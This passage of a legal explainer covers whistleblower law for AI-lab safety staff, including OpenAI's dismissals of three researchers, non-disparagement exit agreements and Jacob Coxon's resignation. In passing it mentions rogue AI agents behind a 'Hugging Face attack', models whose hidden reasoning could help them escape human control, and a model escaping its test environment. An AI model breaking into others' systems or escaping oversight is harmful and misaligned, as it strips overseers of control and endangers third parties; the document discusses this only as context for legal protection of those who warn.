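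Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers from asking for employees' personal messages. It makes an exception for messages that the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, as long as the employer uses them only for that purpose. OpenAI's request probably fell within the exception, in which case the section would not have protected a researcher who refused.

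### What OpenAI and the researchers say

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted by the news site Common Dreams. On 9 October, after the researchers had published a letter, OpenAI's research leaders added that the company had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled.

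The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt releases. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said their conduct served OpenAI's mission and fitted "the working norms of the time". They wrote that they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" and were not The Information's source. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. OpenAI replied that it agreed on both points.

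Each of them reports a different explanation for the dismissal:

- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.
- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replied that "talking to METR was my job".
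- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she once needed the access for work and had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove it. She opened one sensitive message by mistake, by her account, and reported this at once.

All three say they never received a written explanation. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

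OpenAI had a credible reason to investigate, because someone appeared to have described one of its most closely guarded designs to a journalist. Greenblatt was an obvious person to ask about, since he had campaigned on that subject and knew people inside the company. But this does not show that any of the three leaked anything, and OpenAI has not accused them in its public statements of being The Information's source. Its case against Wang is particularly hard to follow, because the spokeswoman also said the company had no problem with the email access itself.

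Because the researchers' messages were set to disappear, OpenAI cannot read the deleted ones and the researchers cannot use them to prove that they were careful. Korbak called the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which may be true, but a researcher with permission to talk to an outsider is safer keeping a copy of everything she sends.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

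In a similar dispute in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than humans.

He gave his own account in a podcast interview that June, which thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarizes. In 2023 he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company formally warned him for doing so. When OpenAI dismissed him the next year, it cited a brainstorming document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and that colleagues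 often shared documents this way. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was why it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI later said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI had two reasons for dismissing him, his memo warning of weak security and an alleged leak. California's rules of proof favour employees in that position, because a protected report only has to contribute to the dismissal. But his memo probably was not a protected report. Weak security at an AI developer did not obviously break any law in 2023, and the handful of directors who received the memo may not have counted as people with authority over him.

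A similar memo would have a better chance of legal protection today. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they protect the weights of unreleased models, so a researcher who shows that the company has neglected those measures is reporting a violation. She should send the memo to her manager as well as to directors.

Balesni says that he had OpenAI's permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, while Aschenbrenner relied mainly on what was customary. Permission is easier to prove than custom, because whoever gave it can testify and may have put it in writing. If an employee relies on custom, the company can say that it never knew what its staff were doing.

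### A letter from Congress, but no reported lawsuit

Press reports up to the end of October 2026 mention no lawsuit or agency complaint by the three researchers, and no official finding about their dismissals. They still have time to sue under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, which generally gives an employee three years.

The researchers would first have to identify a protected report. Their conversations with Greenblatt do not qualify, so they would have to rely on what they told managers and directors. As safety researchers, they were probably covered employees under SB 53, which protects warnings of catastrophic risk even if no law is being broken. Balesni could argue that a model is more likely to escape human control if its design hides its reasoning. OpenAI would answer that he was objecting to a type of design, and that SB 53 requires a "specific and substantial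 danger". His claim would be stronger if he had warned about a particular model and explained what it might do.

Korbak says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. No law entitles METR to access, so this complaint alone probably does not qualify for protection. Anything he told managers about the Hugging Face attack is more likely to qualify, because breaking into another company's computers can be a crime. OpenAI might reply that it never intended the attack, but he would need only a reasonable belief that the law had been broken.

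If one of the researchers proved that he or she had made a protected report and that it contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway. It could no longer describe the breach of trust only in general terms. But the researcher's claim could fail if OpenAI proved that he or she gave Greenblatt secret details of a model's design, because section 1102.5 has an exception for breaches of trade secret confidentiality.

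Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman about the case on 29 October. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, and wanted a promise that it would not dismiss staff who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November.

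The letter also says that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Citing The New York Times, the letter says the executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

OpenAI has political reasons to reply but no legal duty to. Individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer, and the Democrats who signed did not control the committees that could issue a subpoena. Their description of the researchers as whistleblowers is an opinion, and a court would give it no weight.

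### Whom an employee may tell

For an employee who reasonably suspects a violation of law, the main protections are these:

| Recipient | Does California law protect her job? | What does federal law add? |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Job protection for reports of shareholder fraud at listed companies |
| Board of directors | Yes, though a report to one outside director is doubtful | Job protection for reports of shareholder fraud at listed companies |
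| State attorney general | Yes | Trade secret immunity |
| Federal agency | Yes | Trade secret immunity, and job protection for securities reports to the SEC |
| Her own lawyer | No statute lists lawyers, but courts allow her to seek advice | Trade secret immunity |
| Congress | Yes, if she gives evidence to an official inquiry | Probably trade secret immunity, and job protection for reports of shareholder fraud at listed companies |
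| Outside safety evaluator | No | Nothing |
| Journalist | No | Some protection for joint complaints about working conditions |
| The public | Only for political activity | Some protection for joint complaints about working conditions |

Employees usually go to managers and boards first. Their protection when they do so comes mainly from state law, since no federal statute in force protects an employee simply because she warns her manager about an AI model. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers reports of fraud against shareholders, but mainly at companies with listed shares. An engineer at Meta can therefore use it if she tells her manager that the company is lying to investors about a model's safety, but an engineer at OpenAI normally cannot until OpenAI lists its shares.

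The attorney general is usually the best outside recipient, because both section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect reports to that office. A federal agency is a good choice if the suspected violation falls within its powers. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, including those at private companies, and entitles them to double back pay. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the act did not protect a manager who had reported suspected violations inside his company but had not told the SEC before he lost his job.

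An employee can normally show her own lawyer the documents needed to advise her on her case. In *Fox Searchlight v. Paladino* (2001), a California appeal court let a dismissed company lawyer share her employer's confidential information with the lawyers preparing her claim. Company lawyers have an unusually strict duty of secrecy, so a researcher should have little trouble relying on the same rule. Her lawyer can also report to a regulator without naming her.

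Reports to Congress are less clearly protected. Section 1102.5 protects people who give information to a public body holding "an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", and a committee hearing clearly qualifies. A private call to Casar's office might not, because the twenty members who signed the letter are not a committee. Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports to any member of Congress, but only about the kinds of fraud it lists. A researcher approached by a congressional office could ask for an invitation from a committee, or report to the attorney general first.

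Journalists can make a danger public faster than any regulator, but talking to them is much riskier. Boeing dismissed two auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's controls on its financial reporting. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them. The statute lists whom an employee may tell, and neither that list nor the similar one in Section 1102.5 includes the press.

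An employee who posts her concerns online has the same problem. Leaving out confidential material reduces the risk, because the company then cannot accuse her of a leak. But the company may still dismiss her for criticizing it, unless another law protects what she wrote.

### Trade secret immunity

An employee who reports to the right authority may still fear that the company will sue her for revealing its secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 largely removes this risk. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), nobody can be liable under federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets three conditions:

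1. The person makes it in confidence.
2. It goes to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer.
3. Its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity applies to criminal charges as well as lawsuits. It also covers documents that a person files in court under seal, which the public cannot read, so a dismissed employee can use secret test results as evidence of retaliation.

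The section protects any "individual", which includes directors and contractors as well as employees. A director who confidentially gives the attorney general a hidden test report is as safe from a trade secret claim as a researcher who does the same. It protects neither of them from losing their position, and the director may still face a claim for disloyalty.

People who rely on the immunity may have to prove that they met its conditions. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company employee who had taken boxes of documents from the office and given them to his lawyer asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the company's claim at the outset. The judge refused because nobody had yet established what the documents contained or whether he had used them only to report a violation. An employee is therefore safer if she takes only what she needs and records why she took it.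 The section gives no immunity for obtaining documents illegally, for example by breaking into a colleague's account.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns the attorney general about a danger that breaks no law, but under the third condition, the federal immunity does not apply to trade secrets in her report unless she suspects a violation. She would still have a good defense to a trade secret claim, because SB 53 forbids the company to use a contract or policy to prevent the report, so she arguably broke no duty of secrecy. No court appears to have ruled on that defense. She can avoid relying on it if she can also honestly identify a suspected violation, such as a misleading statement about the risk.

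### Outside evaluators

An evaluator such as METR is legally a poor choice of recipient for an employee who expects retaliation, though it may understand a warning about a model better than any public official. It is a private organization with no authority over her, and its staff are not her colleagues, so it is not among the recipients described in section 1102.5 or SB 53. The trade secret immunity does not cover disclosures to it either.

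If OpenAI authorized Balesni to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, the discussion did not breach confidentiality, and OpenAI would need another reason to justify dismissing him. But permission does not make a conversation a protected report. An employer could authorize a researcher to meet an evaluator, dislike what she said there and dismiss her, and neither statute would protect her unless she had also reported the problem to someone it covers. She should therefore send her manager the same concern in writing before the meeting.

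Permission also has limits, and the two sides at OpenAI may disagree about them. A company might approve the person but not the subject, or approve both but forbid messages outside its own systems. Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, and METR had hired Greenblatt. On the public evidence, OpenAI's clearest complaint about their contact is that Korbak also used Signal. An employer may discipline an at-will employee for that. But dismissal is a harsh response to contacting an approved person through an unapproved app, and a jury might wonder whether the company had another motive.

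Anthropic has since set out its rules in advance. In October it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, and said its employees should share information with them, except in certain categories. The exceptions include model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. A researcher there now has a much better idea of what she may say. But if she thinks a new architecture will make models impossible to monitor, she cannot give METR the details it would need to check. She would have to take them to a manager or a public authority.

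### "Pacing the Frontier": staff who speak out together

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI and technology companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*, the letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to manage the pace of advanced AI. The signatories included Wang, staff from Google and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

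The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. This includes employees of different companies who act together, and it can include appeals to politicians. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the US Supreme Court protected workers at a paper company who wanted to hand out a newsletter that discussed the minimum wage and a state law on unions. But the Court added that some appeals have too little to do with employees' interests as employees to be protected.

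The National Labor Relations Act may not protect "Pacing the Frontier", because its signatories were worried about what AI could do to everyone, which is not specifically a problem with their jobs. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), two nurses at a New York nursing home called a state hotline because the building was too hot for its residents. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, held that it did not protect the call, because the nurses were concerned about the residents and not about their own working conditions. Safety researchers who warn of dangers to the public are in much the same position.

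Employees would have more protection if they complained together about how the company treats its safety staff. They might write that managers punish people who report bad test results, or that employees cannot tell which conversations with auditors could get them fired. Protesting together against colleagues' dismissal is also a familiar kind of protected activity, so OpenAI employees who jointly objected to the October dismissals would be better protected than those who only called for slower AI development. They would still have to keep trade secrets out of their complaints.

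The act does not protect supervisors. In 1947, after the Supreme Court had allowed foremen at the car maker Packard to organize, Congress excluded supervisors because it thought employers were entitled to the loyalty of the people who directed their workers. A supervisor is someone who can use her own judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or effectively recommend such decisions. The courts also exclude managers who make company policy. Amodei clearly falls outside the act, and so do most heads of safety teams. A senior researcher who assigns work to two junior ones may fall outside it too, even if nobody calls her a manager. Employees whom the act does cover must complain to the Board within six months.

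California law may protect the signatories better. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers from controlling their employees' political activities or threatening dismissal to influence them. In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that political activity includes supporting a cause as well as a candidate. Asking the US government to help slow AI development fits that description, and employees do not have to show that the cause concerns their own jobs.

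The 90-day presumption of retaliation also applies to these sections. OpenAI dismissed Wang around 1 October, which was within 90 days of her signing the letter if she signed it after the Hugging Face attack in mid-July. She would still find it hard to prove that OpenAI dismissed her because of the letter, because other OpenAI employees signed it and Altman endorsed pacing AI development in September.

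## Resigning over safety: OpenAI's exit agreements and a departure from Anthropic

A researcher who resigns over safety can no longer be dismissed for speaking out, but until May 2024 anyone leaving OpenAI risked losing equity worth millions of dollars unless she promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI has since dropped that condition. Today an employee who resigns mainly gives up the equity she has not yet earned, and she can rarely sue for retaliation afterwards.

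### The release that departing staff had to sign

On 17 May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff from ever criticizing the company. In a passage that Willison quotes, she wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would break it. Employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned by working long enough.

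The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) used that year show how the threat worked. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, an interest in the business similar to shares. A letter told the departing employee that she had 60 days to sign a release if she wanted to keep her vested units. By signing, she agreed to four main things:

- She gave up almost every claim against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing.
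- She would not make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".
- She would keep the terms secret from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family.
- If she broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back her units and recover its legal fees.

Vox later reported that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign. The company had also warned that those who refused might be unable to take part in the sales at which staff turned their units into cash.

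OpenAI's right to insist on these terms was doubtful. According to the letter, the employee had agreed when she received her units to sign "a release of claims agreement" on leaving. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue. She could have argued that she had never agreed to lifelong silence, and that OpenAI could not make units she had already earned depend on it.

California law also limits such clauses. Since 2022, an exit agreement that restricts what an employee may say about working conditions must state that the employee may still disclose conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful (Government Code section 12964.5). OpenAI's non-disparagement clause contained no such statement. But this requirement would not have helped a researcher who wanted to call OpenAI's lawful decisions reckless. No court ruled on either argument, because OpenAI backed down within a week.

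### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. Time puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo wrote online that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain able to criticize OpenAI, though he did not yet know what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him, so his refusal preserved his right to criticize the company but did not allow him to disclose its confidential information.

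The day after Vox's first report, Sam Altman apologized. In a post reproduced by North County Cruisers, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He also said he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 with his signature, as Business Insider reported. The signature does not prove that he had read the provision, but it makes it harder to blame human resources staff alone.

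On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also released them from their non-disparagement clauses, unless the clause was mutual, and promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers. In a mutual clause the company also promises not to criticize the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of its former staff.

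Kokotajlo could keep his units on these terms, but he had decided to give them up without knowing that. Colleagues who signed had presumably believed the threat too, so OpenAI did not have to carry it out to keep people quiet.

The following month, Kokotajlo helped organize an open letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a right to warn the public about AI risks. He told The New York Times, in an article republished by the NZ Herald, that several current OpenAI employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation.

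### What the companies promise now

OpenAI has since published a Raising Concerns Policy. It gives staff an anonymous reporting line, forbids retaliation against those who use it in good faith, and confirms that employees may take concerns to a government agency.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some exit agreements. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the company was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

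Anthropic has since revised this policy and could do so again. A departing employee should check the current version, but she is bound by the document she signs. If it contains a non-disparagement clause, she can ask the company to remove the clause or add an exception for safety. Some protections, such as SB 53's ban on contracts that prevent protected reports, do not depend on company policy.

### What an employee keeps and loses by leaving

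| | After an ordinary resignation |
|---|---|
| Vested shares | She keeps them, but may be unable to sell them yet |
| Vested options | She keeps them if she pays to exercise them in time, often within 90 days |
| Unvested equity | She normally loses it |
| Duty of confidentiality | It continues |
| Freedom to criticize | She has it, unless she signs it away |
| Claims over earlier retaliation | She keeps them, unless she releases them |

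OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). California law generally lets an employer cancel unvested equity when an employee resigns. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker who had taken part of his pay in restricted shares lost them by leaving before they vested. The California Supreme Court held that Citigroup owed him nothing, because he had to stay until the shares vested to earn them.

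Vested equity can still tie employees financially to a private company after they leave. A researcher who had left OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in July that he was worried about what would happen to his locked-up equity, "this huge proportion of my net worth". Someone in his position loses money if his criticism damages the company, even if no contract forbids him to speak.

A former employee who has signed no non-disparagement clause may say that her old employer is moving too fast, that she does not trust its leaders, or that its published safety plans are inadequate. She may not reveal unpublished test results or model designs. If she makes false statements of fact, the company could sue for defamation, but California lets defendants ask a judge early in the case to dismiss weak lawsuits over speech on public issues. If the judge dismisses the suit, the company normally has to pay her legal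 fees.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the first stage of training AI models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years at OpenAI before joining Anthropic in May. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to reach superintelligence first.

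Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he had raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even safety work at Anthropic "felt like being complicit in the race". He also consulted Kokotajlo, who thought he was right to leave.

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months and that staff had to stay six before any equity vested. He therefore gave up all his Anthropic equity but kept what he had earned at OpenAI. He has not said publicly how much the Anthropic equity was worth. If he had stayed until November, his first shares would have vested at about the time Anthropic's stock began trading. Leaving early made his warning more credible, because he no longer stood to gain if talk of immensely powerful AI raised Anthropic's share price.

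Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that competitive pressure would lead companies to cut corners in future. The headline of her article called him a whistleblower. If Anthropic had dismissed him for making that prediction to his managers, however, probably neither California's general whistleblower statute nor SB 53 would have protected him, because the prediction was so broad.

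Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*), but two of its senior researchers replied publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. Marks said he was posting in a personal capacity, and Hubinger gave his estimate as his own view, so neither post was an official response. Within days, Dario Amodei called for slower development, but the company went ahead with its listing.

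On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He asked for "some kind of slowdown" in frontier development and said that a proposed "kill switch" for rogue systems would not be enough. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, appeared by video at the same hearing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines.

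Coxon could speak in general terms without difficulty, but he would have been wise to ask for a subpoena before giving any confidential details.

### Why a protest resignation is rarely a dismissal

An employee who simply resigns has no retaliation claim, because such a claim requires the employer to have punished the employee. The exception is constructive dismissal, in which the employer makes conditions so bad that the law treats the resignation as a dismissal.

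The leading Californian case is *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994). Vincent Turner complained of illegal practices at the brewer where he worked, later received a poor performance rating, and resigned. Under the California Supreme Court's demanding test, the employer must have intentionally created or knowingly permitted conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person in the employee's position would have felt compelled to leave. A bad review, a demotion or lawbreaking by colleagues is not normally enough by itself. Turner lost, partly because he had stayed for years after most of the events he complained about.

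A researcher may find it intolerable to work for a company that releases models she considers dangerous, but she would struggle to show that every reasonable researcher would have to resign, since many of her colleagues will have stayed. Her case would be much stronger if managers had repeatedly ordered her to falsify safety tests, threatened her when she refused and ignored her complaints. She would also need to show that this treatment was legally wrongful, for example because she had made a protected report or refused to break the law.

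If managers demote an employee for making a protected report, she can sue for retaliation without resigning first. If she resigns and cannot prove constructive dismissal, she can still claim for the demotion, but probably not for the pay she lost by leaving. She should take legal advice before resigning, and again before signing any release.

Section 1102.5 does offer departing employees one protection by forbidding a new employer to retaliate against them for protected reports they made in a previous job. If a researcher reported violations at one developer and then joined another, the second could not lawfully dismiss her for that report.

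### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. They said the agreements discouraged staff from reporting securities violations, required them to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive the rewards Congress had created for whistleblowers.

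They relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, under which "no person may take any action to impede" someone from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, can break the rule. A contract's wording can also break it, even if it never stopped anyone from reporting.

OpenAI's 2024 exit release was less restrictive than the complaint suggests. It expressly let former staff give information to any state or federal agency. But another paragraph banned them from disclosing proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent, and it did not repeat the exception for agencies. The release also required an employee who received a government order for information to notify the human resources department promptly. Someone reading those paragraphs without a lawyer might well have concluded that she had to ask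 OpenAI before giving information to an agency.

She also waived any money recovered if an agency pursued a claim "on Employee's behalf". OpenAI could argue that this waiver did not cover SEC whistleblower awards, which are 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects when penalties exceed $1 million, because the SEC does not sue on the whistleblower's behalf. But the year before, the SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards, even though they remained free to report. The SEC does not appear to have penalized OpenAI after the complaint.

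### Which federal rules apply before and after a listing

An employee cannot sue under Rule 21F-17. If she loses her job, she needs the Dodd-Frank Act or section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

| | Rule 21F-17 | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to private companies | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| Qualifying report | To the SEC | To the SEC, in writing, before the retaliation | To a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress |
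| Who can enforce it | The SEC | The employee, in federal court | The employee, starting at the Labor Department |
| Employee's deadline | Not applicable | Usually six years | 180 days |
| Protects outside directors | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

Dodd-Frank already applies to OpenAI, because private companies can also defraud investors when they sell shares. But under *Digital Realty v. Somers*, a researcher there who learns that executives gave investors false safety information in a funding round is protected from retaliation under the Act only if she reports it to the SEC. If OpenAI listed its shares, Sarbanes-Oxley would also protect her for reporting it to her manager.

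Section 806 covers companies with registered securities or a duty to file reports with the SEC, and subsidiaries included in their consolidated accounts. SpaceX's listing in June 2026 therefore extended it to xAI's staff, and Anthropic's listing in November extended it to Anthropic's. Both listings came too late for the best-known dissenters, as xAI had dismissed Devin Kim nine months before SpaceX listed and Coxon left Anthropic two months before its shares began trading. OpenAI has not listed, so its staff are not yet covered. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 because of growing concern about AI safety, according to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*.

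Sarbanes-Oxley gave Anthropic's employees other advantages besides protection for reports to their managers. An employer cannot force a Sarbanes-Oxley claim into private arbitration under an agreement signed before the dispute arose. The employee only has to prove that her report contributed to the punishment. She does not have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate, as the US Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS* (2024). The main risk is the short deadline. An employee who spends seven months looking for another job before calling a lawyer has probably lost this claim.

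Sarbanes-Oxley may also protect contractors' employees who test models for a listed developer. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), which concerned staff of private firms that managed mutual funds, the Supreme Court held that the act protects employees of a public company's contractors. An evaluator could bring a claim under the act against her own employer if it dismissed her for reporting that the developer was deceiving investors. The Court did not settle how far the protection extends to contractors whose work has little to do with investors.

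### When a safety risk becomes a securities matter

The SEC protects investors, so a warning that a model could help someone build a weapon does not qualify merely because the danger is serious. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has broken a securities rule or committed one of the types of fraud listed in Sarbanes-Oxley. For example, the company may have told investors that it completes certain tests before every release and then skipped them.

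Anthropic has already warned investors in its prospectus of a catastrophe too large to insure, so an employee can hardly claim that the company hid the general danger. An employee has a stronger claim if the company describes as a possibility something that has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data. Its parent, Alphabet, did not disclose this and told investors in its next quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let stockholders sue over those reports in *In re Alphabet* (2021). If a developer warns that its models "could" escape their test environment when one already has, an employee who knows this could report the warning as misleading for the same reason.

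Section 806 also lists wire fraud, which can have victims other than investors. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), two employees of a company that ran drug trials had reported colleagues for falsifying data. The Labor Department's review board held that a report of wire fraud need not involve fraud on shareholders. Some judges read the section more narrowly. An evaluator who finds that managers have altered test results before sending them to a customer should also report any effect on investors.

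### How far these rules reach directors

Rule 21F-17 protects directors as well as employees. If a director approaches the SEC, the rule expressly allows the SEC's staff to talk to her without asking the company's lawyers for permission. Directors can also receive rewards, with restrictions. A director who learned of the misconduct from someone else's report or through the company's compliance procedures generally qualifies only if she had good reason to think that reporting would prevent substantial financial harm, if the company was obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days had passed since the responsible people inside the company learned of the matter.

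Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley prohibit retaliation in the "terms and conditions of employment", so, like section 1102.5, they are unlikely to restore an outside director's seat. A director who is also an executive can use them to defend the executive job.

Directors may also be defendants in such a case. Sanford Wadler, the general counsel of the medical equipment maker Bio-Rad, lost his job after reporting suspected bribery in China to the board's audit committee. In 2015 a federal judge in San Francisco held that directors who take part in dismissing a whistleblower can be personally liable under both acts. If the board of a listed AI developer votes to dismiss its head of safety after she reports that investors were misled, a director who disagrees has a personal reason to vote no and have the minutes record it.

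## European and British law and the proposed US federal act: who else is protected

An outside director of an American developer has little protection if she reports her own company to the authorities. European Union law explicitly protects outside directors, and since August 2026 the protection has covered reports that a developer is breaking the EU's AI Act. British law protects employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule, though it may not cover directors. A bill in the US Congress would give employees and contractors similar protection.

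| | Non-executive (outside) director | Contractor | Safety researcher | Reports of a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Protected | Protected | Protected | Not covered, unless national law goes further |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Uncertain | Usually protected | Protected | Covered |
| Proposed US federal act | Probably not protected | Protected | Protected | Covered |
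| New York Labor Law section 740 | Probably not protected | Usually protected | Protected | Covered |

### Whom the EU directive protects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. It protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. Article 4 lists employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, people working under the direction of a contractor or supplier, and members of a company's management or supervisory body, "including non-executive members". Job applicants and former staff also qualify.

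Some people who reported nothing are protected too. A company may not retaliate against a reporter's colleagues or relatives, or against a business that she owns or works for. If an employee of an outside testing firm reports a developer, the developer may not punish the firm by cancelling its contract. California's SB 53, by contrast, protects neither the firm nor its employee.

A reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the directive covers. She may be wrong, and her motives do not matter. The directive includes conduct that obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. It also includes "potential breaches" that are very likely to occur, so Devin Kim's difficulty with predicted violations would be much smaller in Europe.

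### Where to report, and when to go public

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of that acknowledgment, tell the person who made it what it has done or plans to do. The directive encourages people to try this channel first, but they may go straight to a public authority. The authority also has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

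The company must open its internal channel to workers, but can choose whether to open it to directors and contractors. A non-executive director may therefore have no internal channel, and it is unclear whether an objection at a board meeting counts as an internal report. She is safer if she also sends her evidence to a public authority.

The directive protects someone who goes public, for example by talking to a journalist, in any of these situations:

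- She has already reported to an authority, which took no appropriate action in time.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or would probably achieve nothing because of the particular circumstances, such as a risk that someone will destroy the evidence.

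An ignored internal report is not enough by itself to justify going to the press. Suppose, though, that a researcher in Paris learns on Wednesday that her employer will publish a model's weights on Friday without a legally required risk assessment. Nobody can recall published weights, so she has a good argument for going to the press at once. If the company planned to offer the model only through its own servers, she would find it harder to show that the damage would be irreversible.

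### The burden of proof and company secrets

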